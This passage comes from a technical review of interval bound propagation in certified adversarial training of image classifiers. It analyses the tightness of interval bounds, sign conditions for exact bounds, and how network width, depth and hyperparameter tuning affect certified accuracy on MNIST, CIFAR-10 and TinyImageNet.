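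Lyu and colleagues also compared their network with larger ReLU networks that others had trained with CROWN-IBP at 8/255. The best of these reached 33.4% certified accuracy, while the smaller network with the ramp reached 34.8%. Lyu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the greater variety of neuron states. That is plausible, but the ramp also adds trainable parameters, and similar accuracy is possible without it. Shi and colleagues averaged 34.4% with ordinary ReLUs and a twentieth of the epochs. In both cases, making better use of the existing neurons improved certified accuracy more than enlarging the network did.

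### Short intervals can still be loose

Shi and colleagues use "tightness" to mean the length of the intervals. This meaning is easy to confuse with τ. An interval can be short and still be many times longer than the output's true range.

In the earlier example, four layers of H give a true radius of 4ε and an IBP radius of 16ε, so τ is 1/4. Halving every weight reduces each layer's growth factor from 2 to 1, so the IBP radius stays at ε however many layers there are, which is what the new initialisation is meant to achieve. But the true radius after four layers also falls, from 4ε to ε/4, so τ is still 1/4.

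The same thing happens with random Gaussian weights and ReLUs. Take a wide, fully connected layer with n inputs and a very small input box:

- Under Kaiming initialisation, the true range stays about the same from layer to layer, while IBP's intervals grow by √(n/π).
- Under the new initialisation, IBP's intervals stay the same, while the true range shrinks by √(n/π).

For n = 512, that factor is 12.8, so in both cases the layer makes IBP's interval that many times longer relative to the true range. The shrinking signal that hurt early training has the same cause, because a small change to the image passes through the same weights as the image itself.

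Rescaling the weights can't help with certification. In a ReLU network without biases, halving all the weights in one layer halves both the scores and their bounds. The upper bound on the wrong class's lead keeps its sign, so IBP can certify exactly the same images. In the extreme case, a network whose weights are all zero has intervals of length zero but cannot classify anything. Shi and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem. Without full batch normalisation, training can satisfy the bound-size regulariser simply by making the network's outputs small.

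Mao and colleagues checked the difference by recording the IBP loss alongside τ in untrained networks with the new initialisation. As the networks got wider, the loss stayed almost constant, and as they got deeper, it improved slightly. Meanwhile τ fell by orders of magnitude. Judged by the loss alone, a deep network would seem to start out no worse than a shallow one.

Trained networks can also have short intervals but low tightness. When Mao and colleagues trained and evaluated networks at a very small ε, the IBP loss was very low, but so was the tightness. The intervals were short mainly because the input box was small, and the loss rose sharply when the box got larger.

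The new initialisation and the regularisers help training get started by keeping bounds to a reasonable size and more neurons in use, but they don't make a deep network's bounds more precise. Mao and colleagues used both in the experiment where accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers, so exploding bounds are unlikely to be the whole reason for that peak. However, both remedies may well work less reliably at 13 layers than at seven.

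## How training restores precision and what it costs in accuracy

Before training, CNN7's tightness (τ) on CIFAR-10 is about a millionth or less, so the IBP box is at least about a million times too large. After training with the IBP loss, τ is roughly 0.7 to 0.8, judging by the plots on Mao and colleagues' poster, and the box is about a third too large. Rescaling the weights leaves τ unchanged, so training has to change which paths through the network oppose each other.

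### Removing the paths that cancel

In the earlier example of two paths worth +3 and −2, the net effect is 1 but IBP's total is 5. If training changes the paths to +1 and 0, the network still computes the same thing and IBP's total drops to 1, the smallest possible for that net effect. The ordinary loss depends only on net effects, but the IBP loss also rises with the totals, so removing opposing paths lowers the IBP loss without changing the network's answers.

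With one input and one output this is easy. In a real network, however, each weight lies on paths between many inputs and outputs, and a change that removes a conflict for one pair can create a conflict for another. Mao and colleagues worked out exactly when all the conflicts can disappear in a linear network with two layers, W₁ and W₂. The network is propagation invariant, meaning that IBP is exact for every input box, if and only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. In symbols, for every output i and input j, the products

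W₂[i,k] × W₁[k,j]

must be all ≥ 0 or all ≤ 0 as k runs over the hidden neurons. The proof takes one step, because the absolute value of a sum equals the sum of the absolute values only when no two terms have opposite signs.

A network with no negative weights always meets the condition, but such networks are much less expressive and perform worse. The condition does not require every weight to be nonnegative, since different input–output pairs may have different signs, but it is still very restrictive.

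### How few sign patterns remain

When a hidden neuron has nonzero connections to two inputs and two outputs, four paths run through it, one for each input–output pair. The product of the four path values includes each of the four weights twice, so it is a positive square. In a propagation-invariant network, the net effect of each input on each output has the same sign as the path between them through this neuron. The product of the four net effects is therefore also positive, so any three of their signs determine the fourth.

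The poster's example is a product matrix with rows (1, 2) and (−3, 4). It has one negative entry, so no two-layer linear network without zero weights can compute it and have exact IBP bounds. The matrix is an ordinary one, with one output a weighted sum of the two inputs and the other a weighted difference. The matrix H used earlier has the same structure and breaks the same rule.

With d inputs and d outputs, the rule applies to every two-by-two block of the product matrix. The signs in the first row and first column determine all the others, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free. For d = 10, that is 19 of 100, so 2¹⁹ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sign patterns satisfy the rule, or about one in 2.4 × 10²⁴.

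If no weight is zero, IBP is exact only if every input, hidden neuron and output can be labelled plus or minus so that each weight's sign is the product of the labels at its two ends. Flipping the signs of the inputs, neurons and outputs labelled minus then gives a network with non-negative weights. The same holds for linear networks with more layers, where many more paths between each input and output must have the same sign. In a seven-layer network of width 10, there are a million such paths for each input and output. Extra hidden neurons or layers add weights, but the product matrix still has only 2d − 1 free signs.

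Setting weights to zero removes paths between inputs and outputs, which can make the bounds exact. For example, if the first layer copies each input to its own hidden neuron and the second layer applies H, only one path connects each input to each output, so the bounds are exact. In a ReLU network, neurons that are off for an image also remove the paths through them, at least for very small boxes. Training can therefore make the bounds more precise by aligning signs, making the weights sparse or switching neurons off. The last two have limits, because a layer that only copies its input computes nothing new, and a neuron that is off contributes nothing to the output for that image.

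### The theorem that IBP training raises tightness

Mao and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, the IBP loss pushes τ upwards. Let R(ε) be the average IBP loss at perturbation radius ε, so that R(0) is the ordinary loss. The theorem states that

⟨∇(R(ε) − R(0)), ∇τ⟩ ≤ 0

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights and the angle brackets denote the inner product. Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. To first order, then, the part of each step that comes from the intervals raises τ or leaves it unchanged. The part that comes from the ordinary loss can still lower it.

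The theorem covers linear networks with inputs between −1 and 1. It assumes that the ratio of net effect to IBP total is equal across all input–output pairs and remains equal across them as the weights change. It also assumes that, relative to their sizes, each net effect is at most a fraction c as sensitive to the weights as the corresponding IBP total. The paper's main text sets c to one half, but the full proof needs a smaller value when the outputs are sensitive to the inputs. If M is the largest true output radius per unit of ε, then c ≤ 1/(1 + 4M) is enough. For a classifier whose scores can move by 1 under input changes of 2/255, M is about 128, which limits c to about 0.002.

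Real networks are unlikely to meet these assumptions. With random weights, some net effects are close to zero and others are large, while the IBP totals are all fairly similar, so the ratios differ widely. Even if the ratios started out equal, they would not stay equal, because changing a weight into one output changes only that output's ratios.

The assumption about sensitivity to the weights is even harder to satisfy. In the example with paths of +3 and −2, increasing the first path by a tenth raises the net effect from 1 to 1.3, or 30%, but raises the IBP total from 5 to 5.3, only 6%. Cancellation makes the net effect proportionally more sensitive, which is the opposite of what the theorem requires. The assumption never holds in a two-layer linear network, because a small change to any weight moves the net effect and the IBP total by the same absolute amount, and the net effect is never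 the larger of the two. Deeper networks can satisfy it, because changes along different paths may cancel, but strong cancellation in the net effect still makes it harder to satisfy.

The theorem is therefore best read as describing an idealised case. The evidence that IBP training raises τ in real networks comes from measurements.

### Tightness after different kinds of training

Mao and colleagues measured local tightness in a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 after each of five kinds of training. One of them, COLT, runs its attacks on the hidden layers, inside bounds more precise than intervals, and doesn't use IBP. Each accuracy cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

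| Method | τ at 2/255 | Accuracy at 2/255 | τ at 8/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (adversarial) | 0.001 | 81.2 / – | 0.007 | 69.3 / – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 / 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 / 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 / 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 / 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 / 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 / 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 / 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 / 31.0 |

At 2/255, the IBP box is about 1,000 times as large as it needs to be after adversarial training, 30 times after IBP-R, 5.5 times after SABR and 1.25 times after IBP. IBP alone cannot realistically certify the adversarially trained network. If networks behaved linearly, this one would have to withstand changes of 2,000/255, nearly eight times the range of a pixel, before IBP could certify it at 2/255. The IBP-trained network would only have to withstand changes of 2.5/255.

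At both radii, standard accuracy falls with every increase in tightness. At 2/255, certified accuracy is highest with IBP-R, whose τ is only 0.033, and more than ten points lower with IBP. At 8/255, the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy.

The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from the original publications, while the other networks were trained for this comparison. Differences in tuning or verification may therefore explain some of IBP-R's lead over SABR at 2/255, but the gaps in τ are far too large to be explained this way.

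A second experiment varied ε over a much wider range, from 0.00001 to 0.05, and trained a three-layer network with PGD, SABR or IBP at each value. τ barely changed with PGD, but with SABR and IBP it rose with ε until the networks were almost propagation invariant, at τ = 0.98. The SABR and IBP networks had much lower standard accuracy than the PGD networks. Their certified accuracy was also lower at radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255), but it was higher from 0.01 (about 2.6/255) upwards, where the gain in provability outweighed the loss of accuracy. The popular benchmark radius of 2/255 lies between those two values, close to the point where tight interval bounds start to improve certified accuracy for this small network. The crossover might well be different for a larger network, which is harder to verify without tight bounds.

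### Why the propagated box matters more than ε

Plain IBP training propagates a box of radius ε, so the sweep over ε can't show whether τ depends on the robustness target or on the size of the box. SABR separates the two by propagating a smaller box of radius ξ = λε, where the user sets the fraction λ. Mao and colleagues trained three-layer networks with three values of λ and a range of ε, then plotted τ against ξ. Tightness depended mainly on ξ and much less on ε. SABR with λ = 1/4 at ε = 8/255 should therefore be about as tight as plain IBP at ε = 2/255, although its attacks search perturbations up to four times as large.

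On MNIST the pattern was the same except at radii above 0.2. For a given box size, smaller ε gave slightly higher tightness, so box size does not completely determine tightness.

The form of the loss suggests why the box matters. Consider a linear network with one wrong class. Let z be that class's score minus the correct class's score at the centre of the box, and let T be the sum, over all inputs, of IBP's path totals for this difference. The loss on the propagated box is then

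loss = ln(1 + exp(z + ξT))

Reducing T by 1 helps exactly as much as reducing z by ξ. If the box is tiny, removing opposing paths helps almost not at all, so training can focus on separating the classes. As the box grows, reducing the path totals helps more. The perturbation radius ε affects z by changing where the attack places the centre of the box, but T is multiplied only by ξ.

By the same calculation, a small weight α on the IBP loss in MTL-IBP also weakens the pressure on T, although the box keeps its full size. STAPS, a method related to SABR, offers another possible way to do this. It propagates SABR's small box through the first part of the network and runs an attack on the rest. When Mao and colleagues moved more ReLU layers of CNN7 into the attacked part at 2/255, tightness fell while standard and certified accuracy both rose. They saw a similar but stronger trend when they reduced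 λ in SABR.

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these methods do better because they estimate the true worst-case loss more accurately. The tests covered SABR, MTL-IBP and another method of the same kind, all of which can be adjusted continuously from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss with a single coefficient. The settings that estimated the worst-case loss most accurately did not necessarily give the best combination of standard and certified accuracy. The methods did better because the coefficient makes it possible to choose how much of the IBP loss to include.

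### What this means for larger networks

A wider or deeper network starts with lower tightness, so training with the IBP loss has to remove more opposing paths. Mao and colleagues argue that this requires stronger regularisation, meaning stricter limits on the weights, and that these limits can cancel the benefit of the extra parameters. Widening a network should therefore do less harm than deepening it, because it lowers the starting tightness far less.

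The argument is plausible but incomplete. Low tightness at initialisation shows that precise bounds are rare among random weights, but the weight settings that do have precise bounds might still fit the data well. The loss in accuracy depends on where training ends, and two architectures whose initial tightness differs by a factor of a million can both end up at τ = 0.75.

The sign conditions fill part of this gap. In a linear network with exact bounds and no zero weights, adding layers brings no new sign patterns, so most of the freedom that extra weights seem to offer does not exist. This can explain why added depth fails to help, but it explains less well why depth would do harm. A ReLU's output is never negative, so a further layer can copy it unchanged, with one path per neuron and no loss of precision. If the layers are wide enough, a 13-layer network can therefore reproduce a seven-layer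 one along with its IBP bounds. When the deeper network fits the training images worse, training has failed to find a solution that exists. Strong regularisation may make such solutions hard to find, but so could gradient problems or dead neurons.

### High tightness is not necessary

In the four-layer comparison, IBP-R had the highest certified accuracy at 2/255 with a τ of 0.033, which shows that a network can be robust without tight interval bounds. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues examined the same question on CNN7, tuning every method systematically and certifying all of them with the same verifier. At the small radii, 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose consistently as tightness fell, and the best networks had a τ close to 0. MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so by this ordering it also had the lowest tightness.

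A complete verifier can certify such networks because it isn't limited to interval bounds. Besides splitting unstable ReLUs, it can use bounds that track how neurons depend on the inputs, so that opposing paths cancel. If a network has no unstable ReLUs within the allowed input changes, it is linear there, and bounds of this kind are exact even if τ is tiny. Having few unstable ReLUs can therefore help a complete verifier much as high tightness helps IBP. IBP-R penalises unstable ReLUs. In CTBENCH's tests on MNIST at ε = 0.1, a network trained with IBP had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with EDAC, a strong adversarial method.

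How tight a network needs to be depends on the verifier. De Palma and colleagues recommend giving the IBP loss a larger share when the verifier is less precise, but no more than certification needs. Some increase in tightness may still be useful. COLT and IBP-R networks are roughly ten or more times tighter than adversarially trained networks, and verifiers can certify many of their answers but almost none of those from adversarially trained networks.

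At the larger radii, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CTBENCH found no clear relation. Tightness was much higher overall, and networks with similar τ differed considerably in certified accuracy. High tightness therefore does not guarantee high certified accuracy either, and reducing it carelessly at these radii can lower certified accuracy.

### How much of the accuracy loss comes from tightness

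Across methods, higher tightness (τ) goes with lower standard accuracy, but the methods also differ in many other ways, and the figures at 8/255 are hard to explain by τ alone. Moving from IBP-R to SABR raises τ from 0.124 to 0.950 and lowers standard accuracy by 3.2 points. IBP raises τ only slightly further, to 0.977, yet its standard accuracy is another 6.0 points lower. Part of the loss is also unrelated to intervals, since under adversarial training standard accuracy falls by almost 12 points between 2/255 and 8/255 while τ stays below 0.01.

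Switched-off neurons are another possible cause of the accuracy loss, since they raise tightness and might separately reduce accuracy. The evidence from CTBENCH is mixed. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP and TAPS (which, like STAPS, propagates the full box through the earlier layers and attacks the later ones) left fewer neurons active than IBP did, yet both had higher standard and certified accuracy. At ε = 0.3, they kept more neurons active than IBP. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified training methods activated more neurons at the larger radius. The number of active neurons therefore doesn't explain the accuracy loss by itself, though it may explain part of it at large radii.

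Kaulen and colleagues found that the balance between standard and certified accuracy also depends on tuning, through several interacting settings that include the learning rate, the strength of the weight penalty and the radius used in training. They found that CTBENCH's tuning often favoured certified accuracy, which markedly lowered standard accuracy on some benchmarks. Comparing one network per method therefore can't show whether two methods with the same standard accuracy would still differ in τ. A better test would compare tightness across each method's whole range of good settings.

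The sweeps over λ are stronger evidence than comparisons between methods, because they change one setting of one method. Accuracy rose as the box shrank and τ fell, so weaker interval regularisation seems to cause the improvement. But a smaller box also changes the size of the bounds and the number of dead neurons, so the sweeps don't isolate tightness. Performance also drops when all weights are non-negative, which is more direct evidence that forcing τ to 1 is harmful, but that constraint is stricter than propagation invariance requires.

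A mild interval penalty need not reduce accuracy. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) tested a penalty on the size of IBP bounds in networks that predict numerical values and stand in for another model inside an optimisation problem. With a penalty weight of 0.0001, the test error was about the same as without the penalty, and sometimes slightly lower. Stronger penalties increased the error. The penalty acts on bound size rather than τ, and the task is different, but the result fits the pattern at small radii, where a little interval regularisation is useful but a lot hurts accuracy.

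The training method therefore matters for larger networks. The peak at seven layers came from plain IBP training, which raises τ to about 0.7 or more even at 2/255. Methods that reach higher certified accuracy at that radius with τ near 0 constrain the weights far less, so their best depth could be different. There is less reason to expect a difference at 8/255, where SABR and IBP both end up with τ above 0.9 in the four-layer network.

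## What more width and more depth do to trained networks

In plain convolutional networks trained with the IBP loss, adding layers beyond the seventh has lowered certified accuracy, while adding channels has usually raised it by less than half a percentage point. Most of the evidence comes from Mao and colleagues, who varied depth and width over a wide range with one training recipe, and from Kaulen and colleagues, who later tuned five architectures separately.

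### More layers

Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with plain IBP. Certified accuracy on the training images rose up to seven layers and then dropped, while tightness fell quickly up to that depth and then rose.

The fall is expected because a deeper network starts out with much looser bounds. The rise is more surprising because the 13-layer network had by far the loosest bounds before training, yet its τ ended up higher than the seven-layer network's. Training must therefore have removed a larger share of the 13-layer network's opposing paths. Mao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of the stronger regularisation that they expect in deeper networks.

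The causation could also run the other way. If training had left most neurons in the later layers dead, the network would show the same low accuracy and high tightness. Counting the active neurons at each depth would help distinguish the two explanations.

The experiment also covers only one radius, one loss and plain chains of layers without skip connections. Accuracy on training images is the right measure of how well a network can fit, but a slightly worse fit does not always mean worse results on new images. The paper describes a single recipe for CIFAR-10, with one epoch of ordinary training, 80 epochs in which ε rises, and 80 more at the full ε with two cuts in the learning rate. That recipe suits CNN7, but a 13-layer network might have needed a slower rise in ε or smaller steps.

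Kaulen and colleagues partly tested this possibility. They ran a separate automatic search for a nine-layer network, CNN9, over the learning rate, the number of epochs in which ε rises, the weight of the regularisers and several other settings. They did this with IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, again on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Their list of the architectures that produced the best networks includes five-layer and seven-layer ones but not CNN9. A badly chosen training recipe is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem, at least at nine layers.

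Adding two layers apparently did not help even SABR and MTL-IBP, which constrain the weights less than plain IBP. But going to nine layers is a small increase in depth, and the search did not include deeper networks.

*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) provides some indirect evidence. It uses certified training methods to make networks resist attacks, without requiring proofs of robustness. Before training, the IBP loss of a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 was almost 100 times that of a five-layer one, and the loss of an 18-layer residual network was several orders of magnitude higher still. The best resistance to attack occurred at a much lower IBP loss than the residual network's initial loss. Reducing the loss that far required a greater sacrifice for the residual network, which ended up with a worse trade-off. These figures measure the size of the bounds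 rather than their tightness. They also probably depend on the starting weights, since the loss does not rise with depth under the initialisation that keeps interval lengths constant.

### Why boxes need more room than points

Width also lowers tightness before training, but more slowly than depth does. The results so far therefore explain why widening should do less harm than deepening, but not why it should help. Mao and colleagues offer an explanation in a theorem about bottlenecks, which are layers with fewer neurons than the input has values.

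Suppose the data have d values each but really vary in only k directions. Photographs are roughly like this, because neighbouring pixels tend to change together. A linear layer with k neurons can then record how far each image lies along each of the k directions, and a second layer can rebuild all d values from those k numbers. In symbols, the rebuilt image is

x̂ = U_k U_kᵀ x

where the k columns of U_k are the directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Every data point comes back exactly.

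A box around a data point does not. Its corners lie outside the k directions, and projecting them back spreads each coordinate's uncertainty over all the others. If the directions are random, the average radius of the rebuilt box is as follows, for large d:

- IBP gives (2/π) k ε, or about 0.64 k ε.
- The optimal box has a radius of about √(2k/π) ε, or 0.80 √k ε, once k is large too.

When 784 pixels pass through 100 neurons, IBP's box is about 64 times as large as the input box, and even the best possible box is about 8 times as large. The ratio of the best possible box's radius to that of IBP's box is √(π/(2k)), the same tightness as for a random two-layer network with k hidden neurons.

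Both radii grow with k, but k is the number of directions in the data as well as the number of neurons. The growth therefore reflects the difference between simple and complicated data, each passing through a layer just wide enough for it, and doesn't show that narrow layers are better. Spare neurons can help, because a layer with d neurons can copy each input value to its own neuron and leave the box unchanged. A layer wide enough to preserve the images may therefore be far too narrow to preserve the boxes around them.

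Part of this loss comes from how the network compresses its input. The first layer could instead keep only k suitably chosen pixel values, and the second could rebuild the others from them. Only one path would then connect each kept pixel to each output, so IBP would be exact, though the true box could still grow. The theorem is also about rebuilding the input, whereas a classifier has to discard most of it. The theorem makes a benefit from width plausible but doesn't show how large that benefit should be in CNN7.

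It also matters which layers get wider. The wide CNN7 that Kaulen and colleagues adopted from Mao and colleagues has twice as many channels in its five convolutions, but its fully connected layer still has 512 neurons. That layer is by far the narrowest before the output, compared with an input of 3,072 values. If bottlenecks were the main obstacle, this would be the first layer to enlarge.

### Widening CNN7

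Mao and colleagues first trained versions of CNN7 with 0.5 to 16 times the usual width, using plain IBP on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy on the training images rose with each increase in width, but by smaller and smaller amounts, while τ slowly fell. At 16 times the width, the convolutions have roughly 100 million weights, compared with 400,000 in the standard network.

In both sweeps, accuracy rose where tightness fell. This fits the idea that extra capacity helps only as long as training can leave some of the opposing paths in place, which it apparently can at every width tested but only up to seven layers.

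The next experiment used test images and a complete verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The researchers doubled the width of CNN7 on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet and quadrupled it on MNIST. Each accuracy cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. The last column gives the change in certified accuracy in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Method | CNN7 | Wider CNN7 | Change |
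|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 (4×) | IBP | 98.83 / 98.10 | 98.86 / 98.23 | +0.13 |
| MNIST, 0.1 (4×) | SABR | 98.99 / 98.20 | 98.99 / 98.32 | +0.12 |
| MNIST, 0.3 (4×) | IBP | 97.44 / 93.26 | 97.66 / 93.35 | +0.09 |
| MNIST, 0.3 (4×) | SABR | 98.82 / 93.38 | 98.48 / 93.85 | +0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 (2×) | IBP | 67.93 / 55.85 | 68.06 / 56.18 | +0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 (2×) | IBP-R | 78.43 / 60.87 | 80.46 / 62.03 | +1.16 |
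| CIFAR-10, 2/255 (2×) | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 79.89 / 63.28 | +0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (2×) | IBP | 47.35 / 34.17 | 47.83 / 33.98 | −0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (2×) | SABR | 50.78 / 34.12 | 51.56 / 34.95 | +0.83 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 (2×) | IBP | 25.33 / 19.46 | 25.40 / 19.92 | +0.46 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 (2×) | SABR | 28.63 / 21.21 | 28.97 / 21.36 | +0.15 |

The paper states that the extra width improved certified accuracy in all settings, but it fell slightly for IBP at 8/255. The average change over the eleven rows is +0.36 points.

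The two largest gains look less impressive next to older results. Doubling the width brought CNN7 with IBP-R to 62.03%, but the original IBP-R paper had already reported 62.0% for a four-layer network, though with lower standard accuracy (78.2%). At 8/255, the wider SABR network reached 34.95%, while the original SABR paper reported 35.13% for a CNN7 of ordinary width. In both cases, the extra width made up for a standard-width network that was weaker in this comparison than it could have been.

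On TinyImageNet the researchers also tried half the usual width, and the gains shrank as the networks got wider. With SABR, going from half to full width added 0.67 points of certified accuracy, and going from full to double width added 0.15. With IBP the two steps added 0.70 and 0.46.

### Run-to-run noise

Two runs with the same settings give different networks because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. Kaulen and colleagues trained each of their final CNN7 configurations for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with three random seeds and found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, so they treat only larger differences as meaningful. Only two of the eleven changes in the table are large enough, and they are the two with weak baselines.

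The difference between two single runs is noisier still. If each result has a standard deviation of 0.5, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.7. The noise should be smaller on MNIST because nearly all the images are easy, so the same threshold is too strict there.

The rows together are stronger evidence of a gain from width than any single row. If width made no difference, each change would be as likely to be a fall as a rise, and ten or more rises out of eleven would happen about once in 170 tries. The rows are not fully independent, and choices about which runs to publish can bias them all in the same direction. CTBENCH notes that published results in this field are usually the best of three seeds. Even so, a small real gain from width is more likely than none.

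### Where width helps much more

The gains are much larger when the network starts small. Mao and colleagues also used IBP to train a fully connected network with six hidden layers on MNIST at ε = 0.1.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85.70 | 67.71 | 0.871 |
| 200 | 88.42 | 73.77 | 0.857 |
| 400 | 90.31 | 79.89 | 0.803 |

Quadrupling the width of these fully connected networks added 12 points of certified accuracy, compared with 0.13 points for CNN7 on the same benchmark. The largest of the three has about 1.1 million weights, less than a tenth as many as CNN7, and its certified accuracy is still 18 points lower. This experiment matches the bottleneck theorem best, because every hidden layer got wider and each had fewer neurons than the input's 784 pixels. Fully connected networks used to be the usual test case in verification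 research, so a reader of older papers could easily conclude that width matters more than it does for CNN7.

*On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) shows that more width cannot fix training that fails for other reasons. In its experiment, a network with one hidden layer was trained to tell MNIST twos from fives. At ε = 0.04, the IBP training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons, the most that fitted into the graphics card's memory. At larger radii, the error stayed near 50%, which is no better than guessing.

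This is an easier task than telling ten digits apart at ε = 0.1, where CNN7 certifies 98% of the test images. One likely reason for the failure is that ε stayed at its full value throughout training instead of rising gradually from zero. A six-layer network with 400 neurons per layer and a better schedule would probably have done better than this extremely wide one.

Quantum circuits also became harder to certify with more qubits in *Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks* (Andrews, Kim and Mishra, 2026). The gap between test accuracy and certified accuracy on two MNIST digits grew from 0.99 points with 4 qubits to 39.71 with 10, while adding layers had mixed effects.

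### Tuning each architecture separately

Comparing networks at fixed settings can favour whichever one the settings suit, and comparing a single result from each does not show the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy.

Kaulen and colleagues deal with this by comparing Pareto fronts. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both standard and certified accuracy and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of networks that no other network dominates. For example, their search with SABR on the standard CNN7 found a network with 80.15% standard and 64.44% certified accuracy at 2/255. It dominates the double-width SABR network in the table above (79.89% and 63.28%). Their three published MTL-IBP results, 81.54 / 62.82, 79.87 / 64.54 and 79.10 / 64.61, are all on the front, because certified accuracy rises each time standard accuracy falls.

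They compared the standard CNN7 with four other architectures on CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

- CNN5 has three convolutions and two fully connected layers, with about a quarter of CNN7's weights.
- The narrow CNN7 has half the usual number of channels.
- The wide CNN7 has twice the usual number of channels.
- CNN9 has two more layers than CNN7.

For each architecture and each of the four training methods, the search tried 300 configurations, in three runs of 100. It scored them with bounds that are quick to compute, and a complete verifier then checked only the most promising ones. The researchers combined the results into one front per method.

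The wide CNN7 gave very good results across the whole range, which supports the earlier finding that width helps, but other networks were also on the fronts. With SABR, standard CNN7s made up more than half of the combined front and were especially common at the end with high certified accuracy. With MTL-IBP, three standard CNN7s and one CNN5 were on the front. The CROWN-IBP front also included one CNN5, and the plain IBP front included one standard CNN7.

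Each configuration ran only once during the search, so luck can put a network on the front or keep a better one off it. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CNN7 configurations with new seeds, some that had been on the front were dominated by others. A single CNN5 on a front is therefore weak evidence that a five-layer network is competitive. The large number of standard CNN7s on the SABR front is less likely to be due to chance.

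The search also chose its settings by their results on the test images. This is common in certified training, and Kaulen and colleagues did it so that their figures could be compared with older ones, though they call it "clearly problematic". They repeated the search for CNN7 with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings. At 2/255, every front found this way was dominated by the one tuned on test images. Training on fewer images may explain some of the drop, but published accuracies are still too optimistic. When two architectures differ by a few tenths of a point, their order could partly reflect how well each search happened to fit the test set.

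### Does slow verification hide the benefit?

A wider network usually has more unstable ReLUs, so verifier timeouts could hide part of the gain from width.

How much room there is for this depends on the training method. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues also attacked each network. The share of images it still classified correctly under attack is an upper limit on the share any verifier could certify. The results for the standard CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 were as follows.

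| Method | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.99 | 56.10 | 0.11 |
| SABR | 63.61 | 65.56 | 1.95 |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41 | 67.69 | 3.28 |

With plain IBP, the verifier resolves almost every image. Slow verification therefore can't explain why the IBP-trained networks gained so little, unless this changes completely at double the width. With SABR and MTL-IBP, a real improvement of a point or two could go undetected because the verifier leaves some images unresolved.

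When comparing the five architectures, Kaulen and colleagues gave the verifier only 300 seconds per image, instead of the 1,000 in their main experiments. They warn that the shorter limit may favour small networks. They also halved the verifier's batch size for the wide CNN7 and CNN9 so that these networks would fit into memory.

The reported verification times limit how large this effect can be. Verifying the wide SABR networks took 21 seconds per image on average. Since every timeout takes the full 300 seconds, at most about 7% of the images can have timed out. For CNN5 with SABR, the average was under 11 seconds, so the limit is about 3.5%. Most of those images would probably have stayed unresolved with more time, but a one-point difference hidden by timeouts would be enough to change which architecture scores higher.

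For CNN7, cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 lowered the certified accuracies somewhat but left nearly the same configurations on the fronts. If the limit also has little effect on comparisons across architectures, the 300-second limit is not the main reason the standard CNN7 did so well. Kaulen and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. Rerunning only the best wide and standard networks with a longer limit would settle much of the question.

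Training time is a more practical reason to stay with the standard width. The full search with SABR took 227 hours for CNN7 and 400 hours for the wide version. With IBP it took 96 and 164 hours. That is a lot of extra time for a few tenths of a point, though not enough to rule out the wide version for a single final run.

### What tuning gained without a larger network

Mao and colleagues argue that gains of this size are not negligible because they match several years of progress in training methods. This was true for MNIST at ε = 0.3 when they wrote. The best published certified accuracy had risen from about 93.0% to 93.6% over roughly three years, and quadrupling the width of SABR-trained networks added 0.47 points.

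Later work showed how much of that progress came from tuning. In CTBENCH, plain IBP on an ordinary CNN7 reached 93.18% on this benchmark with the published settings and 93.80% after tuning. That is a gain of 0.6 points, whereas quadrupling the width with the same method gained 0.09. Even one setting can matter more than width. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, doubling the strength of a penalty on the size of the weights lowered the certified accuracy of IBP from 55.99% to 55.01%, a drop three times as large as the gain from doubling the number of channels.

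The next table compares the wider networks' certified accuracy with the best result that CTBENCH or Kaulen and colleagues list for the same method on a CNN7 of ordinary width.

| Benchmark | Method | Wider CNN7 | Tuned CNN7, ordinary width |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.23 | 98.26 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | SABR | 98.32 | 98.40 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 93.35 | 94.00 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 93.85 | 93.68 |
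| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 56.18 | 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 63.28 | 64.49 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 33.98 | 35.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.95 | 35.34 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19.92 | 21.82 |
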